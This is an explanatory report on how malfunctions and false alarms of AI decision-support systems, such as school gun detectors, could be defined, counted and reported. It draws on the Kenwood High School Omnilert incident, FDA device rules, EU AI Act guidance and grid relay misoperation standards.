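# Reporting malfunctions and false alarms of AI decision-support systems outside medicine

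## Decision-support systems and how incident reporting works

Police handcuffed and searched a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after an AI gun-detection system flagged the student's bag of crisps as a firearm, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. Which incident register, if any, should record that alert?

The software produced an alert, and people decided what to do about it. This makes it a decision-support system, which is a system whose output, such as an alert, score, match or recommendation, informs a decision that a person makes. Police forces use software that ranks photographs by their likeness to a suspect's face. Child-protection agencies use scores that estimate the risk to children in a family, banks use scores for loan applicants, and flood services use models that warn of high water. A car that brakes by itself is not a decision-support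 system, because no person decides whether to act on its output.

Most failures of these systems are small. For example, an alert is false, a result never appears, or an experienced social worker thinks a score is wrong. An incident register is a collection of reports about failures and accidents that a regulator, another public body, a company or a private group keeps so that somebody can act on them. Whether a small failure reaches a register depends on where in the system it arose, who noticed it, and what the register is meant to collect.

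### From data to decision

Baltimore County's gun-detection system is a convenient example because it has few steps and most of them are visible. Software searches image frames from about 7,000 school cameras for people and the objects around them. Faults can occur before any AI is involved. A dirty lens, a dead network link or a badly lit car park can leave the software with nothing to examine, or with a misleading image. In systems that use records instead of images, such as those that produce loan or child-protection scores, the equivalent fault is a file that is out of date or belongs to somebody else.

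The next component is the model, which engineers have trained on examples. Object-detection models usually give each candidate object a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with the object's resemblance to the weapons in the training images. Errors occur when the scenes on site differ from the training images, or when a harmless object looks like a gun from one angle.

Someone has to choose a cut-off, the score at which the software issues an alert. A cut-off that suits a well-lit corridor may work badly on a playing field at dusk. Even if the model is as good as its makers promised, the alerts can come far too often or hardly ever.

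In Baltimore County, the company's reviewers look at the image and, if they think it shows a gun, forward the alert to the principal and safety assistants in the building and to security staff in the school system's central office. Charles County, another Maryland district that installed the same product in the same year, sends alerts only to its security team; its head of school safety told The Banner that principals are not security experts. The same software can therefore lead to different outcomes depending on who receives the alert. At Kenwood, by the district's account, security staff had already cancelled the alert when the principal, unaware of this, passed it on.

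In the last step, a person decides how to respond, and can act on a wrong alert or dismiss a correct one. This decision also affects what anyone learns afterwards, because a false alarm that a guard cancels within seconds does no harm and may appear only in a log file.

In AI law and policy, the provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, here the company Omnilert. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, here Baltimore County Public Schools. The roles can overlap in practice, since Omnilert's reviewers take part in the district's daily operation every time they forward an image. But the distinction matters for reporting because each side usually lacks information that the other has. The provider can see scores, software versions and cut-offs, and can compare customers, while the deployer finds out what the student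 was actually holding. That finding is the ground truth, the best available account of the facts, and without it nobody can tell a false alarm from a correct one.

### Four outcomes and one cut-off

Once the ground truth is known, every occasion on which the system might have issued an alert falls into one of four boxes.

| | Gun present | No gun present |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
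| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

Moving the cut-off shifts cases between the boxes. In an invented example, a district's cameras capture 100 scenes with a gun and 100,000 without one over a year. With the cut-off at 0.5, the software flags 95 of the guns and 500 of the harmless scenes. When the district raises the cut-off to 0.8, the software flags 80 of the guns and 50 of the harmless scenes, which means 450 fewer false alarms and 15 more missed guns. The share of alerts that are right rises from about 16% to about 62%, so the staff will probably feel that the system has improved, although the model has not changed. To reduce both false alarms and misses, the district would need a better model, better images or a further check on each alert.

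The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *p* be the probability that a gun is present given the score, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. The expected harm is *p* × *M* without an alert and (1 − *p*) × *F* with one, so an alert is worth issuing when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a district regards a missed gun as 99 times worse than a false alarm, it should want an alert at any probability above 1%. Right at that cut-off, 99 alerts in 100 will be false even though the system is working as the district chose.

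A single false alarm is hard to interpret because it may point to a fault or may be one of the false alarms that the provider and the deployer accepted when they set the cut-off. A count over time is more informative, provided that someone also knows how many scenes the system examined and whether anyone has moved the cut-off. If a provider responds to complaints by raising the cut-off, complaints will fall but misses will rise. Misses are much harder to notice, because the control room receives no alert whether the system has missed a gun or there is no gun to detect, and staff learn of the miss only when somebody finds the gun.

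### What incident reporting is for

Incident reporting means telling people who can act on malfunctions and false alarms about them, often outside the organisation where they happened. Reports can give early warning, because a failure that looks like bad luck in one school may be the first sign of a fault in every installation of the product. They also help investigators work out the cause, so that the provider or deployer can change the design, the training or the procedure. Regulators use reports to decide who should be held accountable for a harm.

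Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and dams, and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. These aims are hard to combine because an employee who expects a fine or a reprimand will not volunteer much information.

Aviation separated the collection of safety reports from enforcement. Pilots and other staff can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but it has been hard to copy. When the railways' regulator set up a similar programme, also under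 NASA, only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part.

Voluntary reporting of this sort relies on trust, while mandatory reporting relies on a legal duty and usually covers only severe harm. Mandatory reporting can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which a duty to report cybersecurity breaches to state attorneys general was associated with a 10.1% average fall in consumer complaints of identity theft, possibly because firms became more careful. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups submit what they know. CSET argued for running all of these forms side by side. Its survey of other sectors had found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

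Schemes also differ in who can learn the reporter's name. In an open scheme the name is available, in a confidential one only the receiving body knows it, and in an anonymous one only the reporter does. Whether the public can read the report is a separate choice, since an agency can publish the account of an event and withhold the reporter's name.

A scheme may collect reports of single events or totals. A report on one event can explain how the alert was passed on and why someone believed it. A total, such as 500 false alarms in a year, can't explain this, but it can show a trend if it has a denominator (the number of alerts issued, people scanned or hours run).

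Three terms recur in all such schemes, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed definitions for AI. In Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, they run roughly as follows:

- An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm.
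- An AI hazard is an event, or a series of events, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not, and it counts as a hazard.

Harm here covers people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. Other definitions differ; Wei and Heim, for instance, count near misses as incidents. The choice affects many reports. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of the safety incidents staff reported had done no harm, and fewer than 1% had done major harm.

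Existing AI incident registers mostly depend on someone outside the deploying organisation noticing a problem. The AI Incident Database, a private project, takes submissions from the public. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common form for both voluntary and compulsory reporting, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. When it was published, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor drew its entries from news reports. A monitor that relies on news reports can record an alert that led to a teenager being handcuffed and was covered in the press, but it would miss the same alert if someone cancelled it in time.

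### The medical-device rule

US medical-device regulation is the clearest precedent for reporting failures that hurt nobody. A final rule in the Federal Register (1995) gave manufacturers 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, still included this duty in June 2026. Its section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a report when information from any source reasonably suggests that a manufacturer's device has malfunctioned and that, "if the malfunction were to recur", this device or a similar one "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications "or otherwise perform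 as intended", and counts every claim on the device's labelling as a specification. The FDA's guidance document *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) presumes that a malfunction will recur, so manufacturers cannot avoid reporting a fault by arguing that it was a one-off. Under that guidance, a malfunction is reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote". This applies even if a nurse stepped in before the patient came to harm. The FDA has also applied the rule to faults found during routine maintenance. The Gray Sheet's *Device malfunctions during routine maintenance are reportable* describes a warning letter to Zoll Medical over two defibrillators, one of which had discharged when someone pressed only one of its discharge buttons.

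Manufacturers and importers must report malfunctions. Hospitals, which are the deployers here, must report deaths and serious injuries but may choose whether to report a malfunction. The FDA publishes the reports in a database after removing personal details and trade secrets, and a manufacturer does not admit fault by filing one. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. About 91% of the reports were filed as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI, and fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of the AI reports. The manufacturers of those products may simply have been conscientious, but it is impossible to tell without figures on how often people used each device. Babic and colleagues also argue that "malfunction" is a poor description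 of a trained model's typical weaknesses. A model may do badly on patients unlike those in its training data, or become less accurate as the population changes, even though nothing has broken.

Most other sectors have no comparable rule for AI. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots, and the EU's requirement concerns "serious incidents". A school gun detector is a narrower product, and no counterpart of the FDA's rule requires its provider to report a false alarm because a similar one might cause more harm. If such a rule existed, Omnilert would have to consider whether there is more than a remote chance that armed officers responding to a false report of a gun will seriously injure someone. That part of the test does not look hard to meet. It would be harder to establish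 that the false alarm was a "malfunction", since both the company and the school district said that the system had worked as intended.

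## What a malfunction is when the output is a probability

Whether the Kenwood alert was a malfunction depends on what the software should have done with that image. There are at least three ways to decide this:

- By stated performance, a system malfunctions when it does worse than its provider has stated, for instance in the technical documentation or a contract.
- By intended purpose, a system malfunctions when it fails to do the job for which the provider designed it, whatever figures the provider has published.
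- By reasonable expectation, a system malfunctions when it fails to do what an informed user could fairly count on.

Suppose Omnilert had told the district that one alert in three would be false (an invented figure). One alert over a bag of crisps would then be consistent with the stated performance. If the test is instead the software's intended purpose, the answer depends on how that purpose is worded. The alert was a malfunction if the software is meant to find guns, but not if it is meant to show reviewers anything that might be a gun. Many parents would probably expect a gun detector to recognise a bag of crisps, so by their expectations the alert was a malfunction.

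The reasonable-expectation definition covers some failures that the other two leave out. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic system that reports a patient's risk as log odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. On that scale, 0 means 50% and 1.39 means 80%. Most people cannot convert the figures in their heads, so staff could repeatedly misjudge patients' risk even though the software calculates every value correctly. In another of their hypothetical cases, emergency doctors ignore a triage tool they find useless, and no one files a report because people do not usually think of unhelpfulness as reportable. The drawback of this definition is that a new user may expect near perfection and an experienced one very little, so a regulator would have to decide whose expectations count.

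### The European Commission's draft wording

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of a list of harms, but doesn't define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, proposes meanings for both. Under the draft, a malfunction is "any function of the AI system not performing as intended", or a case in which the system "fails to uphold the performance stated by the provider" in its technical documentation. This definition combines intended purpose with stated performance, much as the US medical-device rule does, but leaves out reasonable expectation.

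The draft gives four examples of incidents or malfunctions: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary system downtime and unexpected system behaviour. Some fit the definition better than others. If a provider states that 5% of its face matches will be wrong, a system that gets one match in twenty wrong is performing as documented, yet each of those errors is a misclassification. Counting every wrong match as a malfunction, on the grounds that the system's purpose is to match faces correctly, would make the stated error rate irrelevant. Behaviour can only be "unexpected" to somebody, so users' expectations become relevant again. Downtime is obvious as soon as it happens, but a drop in accuracy only becomes visible over many cases.

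DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that industry had already criticised the Act's vague terms. The vagueness of "malfunction" matters less for the legal duty, because a malfunction without serious harm does not have to be reported to the authorities. It matters more to a company designing its own log, which must decide whether to record each misclassification. There is also time to settle the wording, because EU lawmakers have postponed the classification rules on which the duty depends, to December 2027 for uses such as policing, education and access to essential services, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

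In a harder example elsewhere in the European Commission's draft, a credit-scoring system "incorrectly flags" a person as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan. It is not obvious what would make that flag incorrect. If the system estimated a 70% chance of default, it also estimated a 30% chance of full repayment. The applicant may be someone who would have repaid, but nobody will find out because the lender refused the loan.

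### The single case and the group

Babic and colleagues argued for medical devices that nobody can settle such a question case by case. They imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, which the patient turns out not to have. Step by step, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. An output of 80% means that the condition is present in about 80 of every 100 cases that receive this output.
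2. It is therefore absent in about 20 of them, even if the system works perfectly.
3. A case in which the condition is absent may be one of those 20, so it is consistent with a correct output.
4. An outcome that is consistent with a correct output is no evidence of a malfunction.
5. In a large group, the number of cases with the condition can differ from the expected number by more than chance would explain.
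6. So only a group of cases can show that the system has malfunctioned.

Their illustration is a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of having a disease, when 30 of them have it. If the output were right, the expected number of cases would be 80. The count would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2), so anything between 72 and 88 would be unsurprising. The actual count of 30 is 12.5 standard deviations below the expected figure. The probability of a count that low by chance is less than one in a trillion trillion, so something is wrong with the device or with how someone is using it.

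If a system gives each of 10 cases an 80% probability and 6 prove positive, that is very weak evidence of a malfunction. The expected number is 8, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and a sound system would produce 6 or fewer positives about 12% of the time. The same proportion in a larger group would be much stronger evidence, because 60 positives in 100 cases is five standard deviations below the expected 80. A school or a small police force may never collect enough cases of its own to tell a bad system from bad luck, but a provider with hundreds of customers could do so in weeks if they all reported their results.

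Step 4 is too strong, because even a single outcome can be weak evidence of a fault. Suppose one system in 100 has a fault that makes the condition present in only 30% of the cases it scores at 80%. A case without the condition is then 3.5 times as likely from a faulty system (70%) as from a sound one (20%), and seeing one raises the chance that this system is faulty from 1% to about 3.4%. That would hardly justify a report to a regulator, but it would justify recording the case, since a run of such cases soon adds up. An error is stronger evidence when the output is closer to certainty. A sound system that gives 99.9% will be wrong once in 1,000 such cases, so a single error there is a good reason to look for a cause, unless the system issues thousands of these outputs a week.

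The arithmetic makes two assumptions that are easily broken in practice. The first is that the cases are independent. If all 100 images come from one camera facing the evening sun, the glare can cause errors in all of them, and the real spread is much wider than 4. The second is that somebody has established the ground truth for every case, or for a fair sample. If staff follow up only the alerts they already doubt, the system will look worse than it is.

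A system can also pass the test and still be useless. One that gave 30% to every one of those 100 patients would match the count perfectly but would not distinguish the sick from the healthy. Statisticians call the match between probabilities and outcomes calibration, and a provider can truthfully claim good calibration for a product that fails its purpose. Many decision-support systems never show a probability. A guard, for example, sees an alert, and the score behind it may not be calibrated. The same test works on alerts if the provider has stated what share of them will be right.

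Some faults can be detected without a large group of cases. Babic and colleagues point out that a device ought to treat similar patients similarly, and that comparing two patients can reveal when it doesn't. Their example is a skin-cancer detector that has come to rely on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and therefore wrongly classifies harmless moles as cancer more often in paler patients. It could then give quite different outputs for two people who are alike in every medically relevant way. A bank could run a similar check by submitting one loan application twice with only an irrelevant detail changed. If the scores differ widely, the bank knows something is wrong without waiting to see whether anyone repays.

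### Objections to relying on groups

Some single outputs are plainly defective. Two of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined were about a hospital monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them. A single case is enough to show that this is a malfunction. The same is true of a risk score of 140%, a score calculated from another family's file, or a face match returned for a blank photograph. In all of these, the fault is visible in the output or in how the software produced and delivered it, regardless of the later outcome. The argument for judging outputs in groups therefore applies only to outputs that a sound system could have produced. Most complaints are still about such outputs, including false alarms, missed warnings and scores that turned out badly.

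Another objection is that if a malfunction is a departure from stated performance, a provider can avoid nearly all malfunctions by promising very little. A brochure might say that a product "supports security staff in identifying potential threats", and 500 false alarms a year would be consistent with that description. The intended-purpose half of the Commission's wording helps only if the purpose is clear. The Commission's separate draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk require providers to describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. However, a provider could still clearly describe a very modest purpose.

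In one case in those guidelines, the provider's description is not decisive. Mondaq cites a program that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The provider may call it an efficiency tool, but the Commission counts it as a safety component because its failure could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. A definition of malfunction could likewise consider the effects of failure as well as the provider's description. So far the Commission has applied this reasoning to products and their components. Stand-alone uses such as policing and education, which probably cover most gun detectors, face matchers and risk scores, are still classified mainly by the provider's stated purpose. A deployer can partly protect itself by putting figures in the contract, such as the share of alerts that should be right at its own sites.

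The words "at its own sites" matter because a system can meet its specification overall and still fail where the population differs. A provider might promise ten school districts that 80% of alerts will be right. Each district receives 100 alerts, of which 84 are right in each of nine districts and only 44 are right in the tenth. The total is 800 correct alerts out of 1,000, which meets the promised 80%, but most alerts in the tenth district are false. Its 44 correct alerts are nine standard deviations below the expected 80. An investigator who pools all the districts will find no malfunction, so alerts have to be grouped by site, or at least by sites that resemble one another.

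Babic and colleagues warn of a mismatch between training data and later patients, which takes two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, for example when a maker trains a glucose monitor on obese younger men and doctors then use it for older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. A tool that learned which patient characteristics predict illness in New York may mislead doctors in California, where the most common chronic conditions differ. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every quarter on significant changes to the training data and the conditions of use, and check how consistently their devices treat similar patients. This would give a regulator evidence about groups of patients, which reports on individual patients can't supply.

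In Europe some of that evidence will exist anyway. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advises providers of high-risk systems to track performance indicators continuously and test accuracy regularly, partly because training data become outdated. According to Mondaq's summary, *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, the agency covers monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents in separate guides. A provider could therefore see a system's accuracy fall for months and have no serious incident to report. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, made a related criticism of the Commission's draft, that it concentrates on single systems and single occurrences. They cite pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. Each algorithm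 may have worked as its provider had stated, and if so, even a large set of its outputs would reveal nothing wrong.

### How power grids count misoperations

Electricity companies in North America have for years used a definition of failure that covers both false alarms and misses. A protective relay monitors current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open, or "trip", when it detects trouble such as a short circuit. It is not AI. Engineers choose its settings, its logic is fixed, and it acts without waiting for a person to decide. But it has the same trade-off as a gun detector between acting when it need not and failing to act when it should.

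The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (PRC-004) defines a misoperation as a failure of a protection system "to operate as intended for protection purposes". Misoperations take three main forms.

| What the protection did | An example | Counterpart in decision support |
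|---|---|---|
| Failed to trip | A transformer develops a fault and its protection does not operate | Miss |
| Tripped too slowly | A relay takes so long to clear a fault that a neighbouring line disconnects too | Late alert |
| Tripped unnecessarily | A sound line disconnects during a fault elsewhere because someone left a signalling switch off | False alarm |

Each form can occur during a fault or in other conditions, such as a power swing, so there are six categories. A slow trip counts only if it caused the protection of some other equipment to operate. The definition does not otherwise depend on consequences, so an unnecessary trip is a misoperation even if no customer lost power and nobody was hurt. The standard excludes trips that staff cause during on-site maintenance or testing.

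The owner must investigate whenever a breaker opens on a signal from a protection system, or because someone stepped in when the protection had failed, even if nobody has complained. It has 120 days to find out whether its equipment misoperated. Once it has identified a cause, it has another 60 days either to produce a plan for correcting it and assess whether the plan applies to its other sites, or to explain in writing why no correction is possible or worthwhile.

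Small failures received this much attention because of their role in large ones. In a 2011 letter quoted in the standard, NERC's president at the time, Gerry Cauley, wrote that misoperations had contributed to nearly all major system failures, except perhaps those caused by severe weather. He added that relays rarely break internally and that incorrect settings, poor coordination between devices and inadequate maintenance are more common causes. The data seem to support this. *NERC MISOPS*, a study of NERC's records that Oak Ridge National Laboratory did for the US Department of Energy, found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of misoperation and that incorrect settings were the leading cause of unnecessary trips on power lines.

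Owners of grid protection systems review correct operations as well as incorrect ones, so a misoperation rate can be calculated. NERC divides misoperations by all protection system operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* reports 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. The Midwest's rate for 2024 was nearly 6%, its lowest in six years, and Bernhagen projected a similar rate for 2025 in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*. These rates are not enough to rank the regions, because one covers a quarter and the other a year, and chance alone could move the western rate by about half a percentage point either way.

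Misoperations are still linked to large failures. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026) reports that they figured in 46 of 70 transmission-related events in 2023 and 34 of 60 in 2024, and that NERC attributed the improvement to its workshops, task forces and analysis. With so few events, the fall from 66% to 57% could easily be due to chance. Misoperation rates also provide little information about causes, and a NERC working group has been preparing an annual report on those. NERC (2026) described it as a "deep dive" for protection engineers, without performance metrics, with the first edition due by the end of 2026. None of this requires making the underlying reports public, and Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, treats what companies submit about misoperations as confidential.

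### What carries over from relays

The most useful part of NERC's standard to borrow is probably its treatment of settings. Under the standard, a relay that trips because an engineer entered the wrong value has misoperated, even though it did exactly what its settings required. If schools had the same rule, a badly chosen cut-off would count as a cause of failure, and Omnilert and the district could not have closed the matter by saying that the system had worked as intended.

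Grid engineers get around the problem of the single case by counting each unnecessary trip when it happens and judging the protection by its overall rate. A deployer of AI could likewise log every false alert as an error without accusing anyone of supplying a faulty product, and keep the word "malfunction" for plain defects and for error rates that chance cannot explain. The provider's stated error rate would then matter only when deciding whether there was a malfunction, and would not justify leaving an error out of the log.

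Establishing the ground truth will be harder than for relays. After a trip, engineers can usually reconstruct from recorded currents and voltages what the relay should have done. When a relay fails to trip, backup protection typically clears the fault, and its operation leaves a trace. A missed gun or a child wrongly scored as safe may leave no trace for months, or ever. A school could count its false alarms almost as thoroughly as a power company does, but it would have to look for its misses, for instance by staging tests with replica weapons.

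Copying one part of the grid's definition would be a mistake. NERC judges all the layers of protection around a piece of equipment together, so the failure of one relay is not a misoperation if another does the job in time. Under this rule, the software, the company's reviewers and the district's security staff at Kenwood would count as a single system. If the security team's cancellation had reached everyone, there would have been no misoperation to count, even though the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun.

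## False alarms and how to tell them from justified warnings

A false alarm is an alert that occurs when the condition it signals is absent, so identifying one requires knowing what that condition is. Omnilert says it built its system to send trained people "anything that could be a firearm", according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. By that wording, almost no alert is false. A better test for reporting is whether the condition that recipients would act on was present. School staff and police respond to guns, so an alert is false if there was no gun.

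Some other alerts look like false alarms but need a separate entry:

- A nuisance alarm is correct by the system's own rule but calls for no action. A camera system produces one when it detects the holstered pistol of a police officer who works at the school.
- An unverifiable alert is one for which nobody can establish whether the condition was present, for instance because the person had left before anyone looked.
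- An alert cancelled in time is one that a reviewer withdraws before anybody acts on it. Most of these are probably false, but a reviewer can also cancel a correct alert by mistake.

Whether an alarm is false also depends on what the machine is meant to detect. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) notes that metal-detection sensors cannot distinguish keys or coins from weapons. A plain metal detector that sounds for a bunch of keys has correctly detected metal, so its alert is a nuisance alarm. An alert for a laptop is a false alarm if it comes from an AI scanner that a school bought to pick out weapons.

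A false alarm can still be a justified warning. A gun-detection alert is justified if the evidence available at the time made a gun likely enough for the alert to be worth issuing. If a camera shows someone pointing a realistic replica at another student, the alert is false but still worth issuing. A correct alert can also be unjustified. If a system flagged every student in a corridor, its alert about the one who had a gun would be no better founded than the rest. An incident log therefore needs separate fields for whether the condition was present and whether the alert was reasonable. Otherwise, a provider could enter "reasonable" in place of "false" and report very few false alarms.

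### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

The share of alerts that are true depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition in which the system gives an alert. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition in which it stays silent. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. Then:

share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

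The share of alerts that are true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, true and false. Suppose a hypothetical gun-detection system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%, and one scene in 100,000 contains a gun. Out of 100,000 scenes, the system will almost certainly flag the one with the gun, but it will also flag 1% of the other 99,999, or about 1,000 scenes. Roughly one alert in 1,000 is therefore true.

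| Scenes that contain a gun | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

The system is the same in every row. A provider that tests its product on images, half of which show guns, can truthfully state that 99% of alerts were right, while a school that buys the product may find that nearly all the alerts it receives are wrong. A contract that promises a share of correct alerts therefore means little unless it also gives the base rate.

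An alert from such a system is still informative, because it raises the chance of a gun in the scene from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. That is reason enough for a person to look at the picture, but not to send armed officers. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because the system already finds nearly every gun. To make half the alerts true at this base rate, the provider would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 harmless scenes to about one in 100,000.

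Few real values of these quantities are available. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark for its article *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

### Baltimore City's scanners

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. Students walk through them on the way in, and staff search anyone who sets off an alert. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, officials told a city council committee that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger alerts, nearly all for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners had detected one BB gun in the school year up to January 2026, and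 no weapons the year before.

That comes to about 4,200 alerts a morning. Assuming 90 school days had passed by then, the scanners had checked about 1.26 million entries and given about 378,000 alerts, one of which led to a weapon.

The rarity of weapons explains only part of this. Since almost every entry is harmless and 30% of entries set off an alert, the specificity is about 70%. A scanner with a specificity of 99.9% would have given about 1,260 false alarms over the same period, 300 times fewer, though the vast majority of its alerts would still have been false.

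Whether the remaining excess is a malfunction depends on what Evolv promised. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. Undark reports that a 2024 settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. The false alarms look like a malfunction when judged by the advertising that the agency considered deceptive, but like part of the design when judged by what the district now knows and accepts. The Maryland Center for School Safety adds that what walk-through detectors of this kind find, especially small knives, depends on their sensitivity settings, so a district can reduce searches by lowering the sensitivity, but the detectors will then miss more weapons.

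On these figures, the steady 30% rate is better described as a result of the product's design and present settings than as a fault. A jump to 45% in a week, or a rate of 60% at one school while its neighbours had 25%, would be a reason to suspect a fault. A district could notice either pattern by logging its alerts by school and by day.

The district's chief of staff, Alison Perkins-Cohen, told the committee that the scanners seem to act as a deterrent. If so, they lower the base rate of weapons, and with it the share of alerts that are true. But the district would also have found only a single BB gun if students hardly ever brought weapons anyway, or if the scanners missed the ones they brought. The alert figures alone don't show which explanation is right. Testing the scanners with concealed replicas would help, as would counting the weapons that staff find inside the schools by other means.

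Each of these false alarms causes little disruption. A student has to open a bag, and staff search it for an assumed 20 seconds. At that rate, 378,000 false alarms take 2,100 hours of staff time, spread over 27 schools.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

A single false alarm at Kenwood, in Baltimore County, cost far more. The outline is not in dispute. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was waiting outside with three friends for a lift home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

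- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued the alert for review.
- At 7:05 to 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 the first police officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

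By the time police arrived, the people responsible for checking the alert had known for 17 minutes that there was no threat. The wording had also become more certain as the alert was passed on, although nobody had found new evidence. Trained staff were originally asked to review an image, but the precinct's officers responded to a report of a person with a weapon.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, it found that the movement, position and angle of the hand had triggered the alert, not the crisp packet itself. Fifteen people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on a phone. The investigators wrote that doing this could cause a user to overlook the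 cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not verify this because it had no attendance logs.

The report also warned that the district loses control over alerts once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that school executives and police train twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations.

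Four students sued on 17 November 2026, and the defendants include Omnilert, the county, its police department and the school system (Kelleher, *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*). No court has ruled on the allegations. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* gives the most detailed summary of the complaint. It reports that the alert had a confidence rating of 90% and that Omnilert's own monitoring team approved the image before forwarding it. The three officials who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps. More than ten minutes later, the principal sent a screenshot from the original alert to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. At least six police cars came. The complaint describes eight officers, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). They ordered the four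 students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, and one officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert."

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the students want damages and an order that would stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. The district was still using the system in all its schools that month, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

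The Inspector General's findings and the students' claims differ on several points.

| Question | Inspector General | Students and their lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the alert? | The movement, position and angle of a hand | A bag of crisps |
| What did the principal do about the cancellation? | Did not notice it until afterwards | Overrode it |
| How often are alerts false? | Fewer than 1% required alerting the police | More than 99% were false positives |
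| Did race play a part? | No sign of bias in the software | White students would probably have had a different experience |

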